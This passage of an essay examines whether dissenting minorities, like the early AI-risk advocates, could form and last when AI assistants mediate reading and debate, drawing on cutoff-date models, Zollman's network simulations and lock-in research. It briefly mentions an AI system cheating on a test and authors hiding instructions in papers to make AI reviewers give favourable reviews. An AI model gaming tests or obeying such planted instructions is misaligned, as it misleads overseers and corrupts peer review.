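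Today an assistant could help translate such a proof into a formal language, and a separate program could verify every step. People would still have to check that the formal version states the same theorem. But the program's result wouldn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many mathematicians believe it, and nobody would have to trust the assistant.

The claim that bacteria cause ulcers was harder to check because reading couldn't settle it, but an assistant could have suggested an experiment that would. In 2010, neither reading nor an experiment could settle the programmer's question. An assistant could have checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. It couldn't have tested how a superintelligence would behave, so any probability it gave would have come largely from the opinions in its training text. Current language models give the same 10% as the surveyed AI researchers.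 A model from 2010 might well have given a figure below 1%, like several of the people Alexander Kruel interviewed. The programmer would have learned little from either figure beyond what people were writing at the time.

### Asking a model from the past

A current assistant can't show how an AI adviser would have treated the argument in 2010, because its training text includes what happened next. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) cites researchers who argue that neither prompts nor further training remove a modern model's knowledge of later times. The alternative is to train a model from scratch on text written before a chosen date.

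Several such models exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, of English text from before 1931. In a test on nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events, the model predicted the wording less well for events after 1930 than for earlier ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model whose text ends in 1913, while a modern model predicted the wording about equally well for every period. The cutoffs therefore seem to work, at least roughly.

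Researchers could test this directly by asking a model like talkie about views that most experts rejected in 1930. Some later proved right, such as Wegener's continental drift and J Harlen Bretz's claim that an enormous flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington state. Others proved wrong, such as the physicist Dayton Miller's claim to have measured the Earth's motion through the ether and the biologist Alexander Gurwitsch's claim that living cells emitted rays that made other cells divide. Researchers would ask how likely each view was to be right and whether it deserved a modest investigation. They could then ask again with the names removed, to see how much status affected the answers.

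The score would be how often the model ranked a vindicated view above a refuted one. A model that followed expert opinion should score around 50%, because experts had rejected both kinds. The test would need many cases to limit the effect of luck. With 20 views of each kind, a model that guessed at random would score above 65% about one time in 20. With 50 of each, it would score above about 60% equally often. Even if a model scored well, its favourable answer about a new view would not be reliable, because false alarms vastly outnumber true ones outside the test.

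Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether models trained on old text can arrive at later discoveries, but they report no test on contested theories, so we don't know how talkie would respond to Wegener's theory. The closest result comes from a model trained on text from before 1900, then trained further to reason about observations that the physics of the day could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports that it scored 0.58 on its maker's own test. The accepted theory really had failed in those cases, so a model that had learned to reject every accepted theory could also do well on them, and that model would also accept Miller's claims.

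Models trained on old text can also pick up modern knowledge and habits. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, probably because later text had slipped into its training data, and news of Wegener's success could slip in the same way. They also used Claude, Anthropic's modern assistant, to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, and they concede that this shaped its behaviour. One earlier version began answering in lists after such training. A modern judge could also pass on modern ways of handling unpopular opinions, which would spoil the test. The 1913 model avoided some of this because its makers took its training answers directly from historical documents.

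A model with a 2010 cutoff could answer the programmer's question more directly. *Lüshi-1840* mentions that finance researchers train families of models, each with a different cutoff year, so that knowledge of later prices can't leak into their forecasts. Someone could give one of these models the AAAI report and Omohundro's paper, then ask whether the institute's warning deserved attention. Asking several times, with and without the panel's name on the report, would show how much the answer depended on the panel's authority.

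## Could a dissenting minority still form and last when AI mediates debate?

If an AI assistant had talked one programmer out of his concern in 2010, someone else could still have read the same papers and reached a different view. The safeguard of independent reading weakens when AI systems find, summarise, rank, write or judge much of what people read. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, note that generative AI is already a leading way to search for and interpret information, and that it mostly gives everyone the same kind of answer.

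### What the early advocates had

The early advocates could publish cheaply, had a few donors who made up their own minds, and were partly insulated from the profession's judgement. They also had plenty of time, because nobody was close to building the machines they feared. People who dissent about AI today may not have as much time.

Dissenters can still post on LessWrong without a degree or an editor's approval, and AI makes the writing quicker. The bigger change is in how readers find the essays. In 2010 a curious student might follow a link and read twenty of them, whereas a student who asks an assistant now gets a few paragraphs and may never learn that the site exists. Assistants are trained on what people write, though, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a group can gain weight in the training data by producing more text. That favoured a community that wrote a million words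 of essays, but the advantage shrinks once anyone can generate as many.

Donors matter because a small group needs only one or two to agree. Jaan Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky considered the same institute with much the same information, but Tallinn gave it money and Karnofsky declined to recommend it. Suppose a minority approaches ten donors, each with a 10% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is about 65%. If all ten follow the same assistant, which has a 10% chance of recommending the grant, that chance falls to 10%. An average of one donor agrees in both cases, but a small group needs its first donor far more than its tenth.

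The advocates were isolated partly by choice. Transformer describes a 2023 post in which David Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and were too busy. As a result, some researchers who study how computers process language complained that newcomers from the safety community kept reinventing existing methods.

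But isolation also meant that a student could read the essays before anyone with authority told her they were silly. Now an AI assistant can tell her the profession's verdict the first time she discusses them. A group could avoid this by setting up its own assistant with its own reading list, as Collins and colleagues did with alternative physics, but that would protect a group of cranks as well as it would a sound minority.

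### Four researchers and a new treatment

Isolation can help a whole community as well as its dissenters. Philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) explains how, using the example of four medical researchers. They understand the old treatment well, but they can find out whether a new one is better or worse only by trying it. Each researcher uses whichever treatment she thinks is better. Only two of them, C and D, think the new one has more than a 50% chance of being better, so only they try it.

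Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both have bad luck. Each gets a result that had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds.

| Researcher | Belief at the start | If everyone sees both results | If C and D each see only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
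| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone sees both results, all four researchers end up below 0.5 and go back to the old treatment. They then get no more evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in the first round is 16%. If C and D can't see each other's results, D stays above 0.5 and tries the new treatment again.

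D may still give up, since one more bad result would lower her belief to 0.46. But each new result has a 60% chance of being good, and she has a one-in-three chance of never giving up, compared with zero in the fully informed group. If her next three results are good and B can see them, B's belief rises from 0.30 to 0.59 and B starts trying the treatment too.

Zollman then simulated small groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In a ring, each researcher saw only the results of her two neighbours. A wheel was a ring with one researcher at the centre whose results everyone saw. In a complete network, everyone saw everyone's results. The ring settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was much faster. When Zollman tested every possible network of three to six researchers, those with more links generally learned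 faster and made more mistakes.

The early advocates were in roughly D's position, since they kept working on an option that most of the profession had dropped. The comparison is loose because, unlike D, they could not run experiments. Because they were isolated, they kept making their argument until other people had machines to apply it to.

A minority can also have too much protection. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that a group can keep several options open if its members either see little of each other's work or start with extreme beliefs. When both are true, the disagreement never ends. The 37-year disagreement over cold fusion may be an example, since the researchers who work on it are both isolated and convinced.

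### Only when the problem is hard

Zollman had given the two treatments almost equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of values, and the benefit of isolation mostly disappeared. In groups of ten, with each researcher treating 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and was gone at 52.5%.

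Larger groups also needed less protection. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and the ring 100% of the time. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977, a delay few patients would accept for a gain of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that isolation helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, the researchers are few, and each round brings little data. Even then, they argue, there are better remedies than cutting communication, such as relying on stubborn members who keep investigating the less promising theory. They also mention a model in which biased agents try to win the community over and better-connected groups do better. That result matters if the companies selling AI assistants have their own views about the dangers of AI.

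This objection narrows Zollman's result but doesn't rule it out for AI risk. Around 2005, very few people were working on the question and they had almost no data, which made it an extremely hard problem. Stubbornness may also be able to replace isolation, and the early advocates were very stubborn. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) now agrees that diversity matters little in easy problems. He adds that in several experiments, groups of people solving search problems sometimes did better when they could see less of each other's work.

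### Does a shared assistant connect everybody?

An assistant that everyone consults resembles the researcher at the centre of the wheel. If it passed on everything it learned, it would turn the wheel into a complete network. But journals and the internet had already connected most researchers before ChatGPT appeared, so assistants may add fewer links than this suggests. They may do more to change what people receive through those links, because an assistant often shares only a conclusion, while the researchers in Zollman's model share their results.

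Zollman's 2025 review uses a bag of marbles to explain why hearing only other people's conclusions can mislead. Players draw three marbles each and announce in turn whether they think the bag holds more red or more blue. The fourth player draws two blue and one red, so her own evidence favours blue, but all three players before her have said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel her evidence. So she says red too, and so does everyone after her. She learned almost nothing from the third player's announcement, because he was copying as well.

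Each player behaves sensibly, yet the group can be wrong while most of its evidence stays hidden. Real groups fail in much the same way in experiments. They sometimes benefit when a player ignores the others and goes by her own marbles, because the players after her then learn something new. An assistant that reports only that "experts are sceptical" leaves its users in the fourth player's position. The AAAI panel did this to its readers in 2009 when it published a verdict without reasons. An assistant that passed on the reasons, or said it had found none, would do much less harm.

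The problem gets worse if the assistant also learns from the people it advises. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, each person repeatedly moves towards an average of her contacts' opinions and the AI's answer, while the AI moves towards a weighted average of everyone's opinions. The population consists of a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. If the AI updates quickly, it largely repeats the majority's views back to the majority. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, above a certain updating speed, no choice of weights reliably leaves people better informed than they would be without the AI. Giving the minority extra weight can help when the two groups mix a fair amount, but can backfire when they hardly mix.

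In the model, several local AIs, each trained on people who know about a particular subject, do better than no AI. Replacing them with a single global AI makes people worse informed about at least one subject. This is an argument for letting a community like LessWrong run its own assistant, though the theorem assumes the local group knows something about its subject.

Everyone ends up agreeing in every version of this model, so a minority can't last. The model shows only how much of the minority's knowledge survives in the consensus. Real dissenters, though, usually refuse to average their opinions with anyone else's.

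A single source may also be bad at spreading a new idea. Zollman's review describes ideas that people adopt only after hearing them from two or more others, and some evidence that ideas spread this way on social media. Such ideas spread well in a tight cluster of friends but not in a network where everyone is connected only to one hub, because only the hub can hear the idea from more than one person. LessWrong's readers repeatedly encountered each other's arguments, which people would not do by occasionally asking an assistant a question.

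### Why back an unlikely idea?

A community can gain from its dissenters even when they are probably wrong. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher called this the division of cognitive labour. He argued that a group of scientists does best when its members work on rival theories, even if they all agree on which theory is most likely to be true.

Suppose ten researchers face a problem that only one of two approaches can solve, with an 80% chance that it is X and a 20% chance that it is Y. One researcher working on the right approach has a 50% chance of solving the problem, and each extra researcher halves the remaining chance of failure. If all ten work on X, the group has about an 80% chance of success, and the tenth researcher adds almost nothing to it. Moving one researcher to Y raises the chance to about 90%, and moving a second raises it to about 95%.

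Kitcher thought that ambition could produce this division, because a researcher who moves to Y will share the credit with fewer people if it works. But if all ten ask the same assistant which approach is more promising, it will correctly answer X each time, nobody will move, and the group's chance will stay at 80%. An assistant that favours already famous work also reduces the credit a researcher on Y can expect. The best question for a prospective dissenter is which approach has too few people working on it, and an assistant that knew what everyone was doing could answer that better than any individual.

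The burden of investigating an unpopular option falls on the investigator, while everybody else benefits, so Zollman predicts in his review that people will do too little of it. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI. In its simulated population, members can find things out for themselves, learn from each other or learn from an AI that has learned from everyone. Learning from the AI takes very little effort, but that alone may not improve the population's understanding in the long run, because someone still has to discover things for the AI to pass on.

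### Can AI lock a false belief in?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worry that chatbots and their users could make a false belief permanent. A user tells a chatbot what she thinks. The developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, and that version repeats her view to her. She takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, although she has only counted her own opinion twice. The developer then trains the following version on her more confident statements.

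In their mathematical model, one AI advises many users, each of whom keeps taking her own imperfect measurements of some quantity. A trust of 1 means counting another's belief as fully as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1.

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction makes it certain that the group will go wrong, even though sound new evidence keeps arriving. If trust is below the threshold, everyone reaches the truth.

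In this model, a dissenter who gave the AI no weight would still reach the right answer, because she would go on learning from her own measurements. But she could not persuade other users directly, because users never talk to each other. She could influence them only through the AI, which would count her as one voice among a hundred.

The threshold looks worryingly low, partly because the model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns without relying on people. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people trust each member of a large crowd less than they trust a friend. If trust in each user falls as fast as the number of users grows, adding users brings the group no closer to the threshold.

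The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, whose only information came from them. On all four questions tested, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new facts.

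Qiu and colleagues studied real behaviour using WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users of a public website. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. The variety of these ideas in users' messages took a downward turn at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of the model. Over the whole year, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures fell after the updates, but only two fell by more than chance could easily explain.

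Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. It's also hard to tell what people believe from what they type, since someone who stops asking a chatbot about abortion may not have changed her mind about it. The results are a good reason for AI companies, which have far more data, to run proper experiments, but they don't show that AI has locked in any belief so far.

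### Better careers, narrower topics

The evidence from science covers a much longer period. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, including about 311,000 that a language model identified as using AI in the research. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading research teams 1.37 years sooner.

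A typical sample of papers that used AI spanned a range of topics 4.63% smaller than a sample of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI study also cited one another 22% less often, so they looked more like separate responses to one famous result than a new field. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and that a topic's popularity or funding made little difference.

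If this pattern continues, it will discourage dissent of the kind the early advocates practised. Nobody had data on how a superintelligence would behave, so a young scientist who wanted citations would have had good reason to choose another topic. The narrowing is small, however. The 4.63% figure describes only AI papers, which made up 0.75% of the total, and doesn't show that science as a whole narrowed by that much. Most of these scientists used AI to analyse data, not to choose what to study, and the evidence on language models is still preliminary. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

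*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that research using AI tends to be more novel and to attract more citations, though much depends on how the researchers use it. Both findings can be true, because individual papers can become more original while their authors crowd into fewer areas. A lone dissenter benefits from the added originality, but the crowding leaves her with fewer colleagues.

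### More dissent, good and bad

The best reason for optimism is that a handful of people can now do work that once needed an institution. The Singularity Institute of 2009 produced mostly essays and plans. A group of that size today could use AI to search the literature, write the code for an experiment and present the results in the form reviewers expect. That would help the researchers in Krueger's post who didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, but not those who already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

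Hao and colleagues found that the teams behind papers that used AI were about 19% smaller than other teams, with 1.33 fewer members on average, mostly because they had fewer junior researchers. This is modest evidence that AI could make unpopular projects easier to staff, since they would need fewer people. But junior researchers have usually been the easiest for a minority to recruit, so a field that hires fewer of them may produce fewer converts.

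Demonstrations may help dissenters more than papers do. A small group can now show a sceptic a real system cheating on a test, as METR did, which the early advocates could not. But Transformer reports that a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 graphics chips to train, whereas a handful was enough to train a language model less than a decade ago. Unlike other dissenters, the people most worried about these systems can therefore study them only as far as the companies that build them allow.

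Cranks can use the same AI tools. In the earlier example of 200 alarms, investigating the 11 that passed a screening test cost about $110 million. Suppose AI makes false alarms ten times as common but leaves the number of true ones unchanged. About 100 alarms would then pass the test, and investigating them would cost $1 billion for the same four in five chance of finding the real one. If AI also made the false alarms more convincing, the cost would rise further.

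People with too much to read tend to rely on those they already know. Applications to one AI safety training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, Transformer reports. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told the magazine that it is much easier to take someone he already knows, because he has to vet a stranger from the internet. That is understandable, but it would have kept out Yudkowsky in 2000. Overworked academics already hand so much of their reviewing to ChatGPT that a leading machine-learning conference has condemned the practice. It has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell AI reviewers to give favourable reviews.

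AI could restore the balance by making investigation cheaper too. If the cost of checking an alarm fell from $10 million to $1 million, checking the 100 alarms would cost roughly what checking 11 did before. Such a drop is plausible for mathematical proofs and claims that a laboratory can test, but much less likely for claims about machines that nobody has built. Good dissenters about the future of AI would therefore probably be among the hardest to find.

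### Could it take less than 23 years?

About 23 years passed between the founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 and the extinction statement in 2023. The early advocates took about eight years to work out their argument, if Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper marks the end of that stage. Nick Bostrom's book presented it to a wide audience six years later, and the statement came nine years after the book.

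The next minority with something important to say about AI may have far less time. Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents gave a timeframe of only 6 to 12 months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years in the rest of the world. METR reported in 2025 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months, which suggests a slower pace. Even at that rate, systems that could do one-hour tasks at the start of a five-year correction would be doing tasks of nearly 400 hours by the end.

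AI could shorten the first stage most. Yudkowsky spent his early years on a plan he later gave up, and an AI critic might have found its faults in weeks. News of an argument also spreads faster than it did in 2008.

Acceptance is harder to speed up safely. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds when machines surprised them. Faster progress brings such surprises sooner, but it also brings the danger sooner, which leaves no extra time to respond. An assistant that everyone trusted could produce agreement within months, but Zollman's simulations suggest that on hard questions, the groups that agree fastest are wrong more often. Whatever software they use, students who read about the risk online also need years to become professors or officials.

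Changing what people do may be the slowest stage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the state passed it, which is normal for new legislation but also about as long as Amodei thought the world might have.
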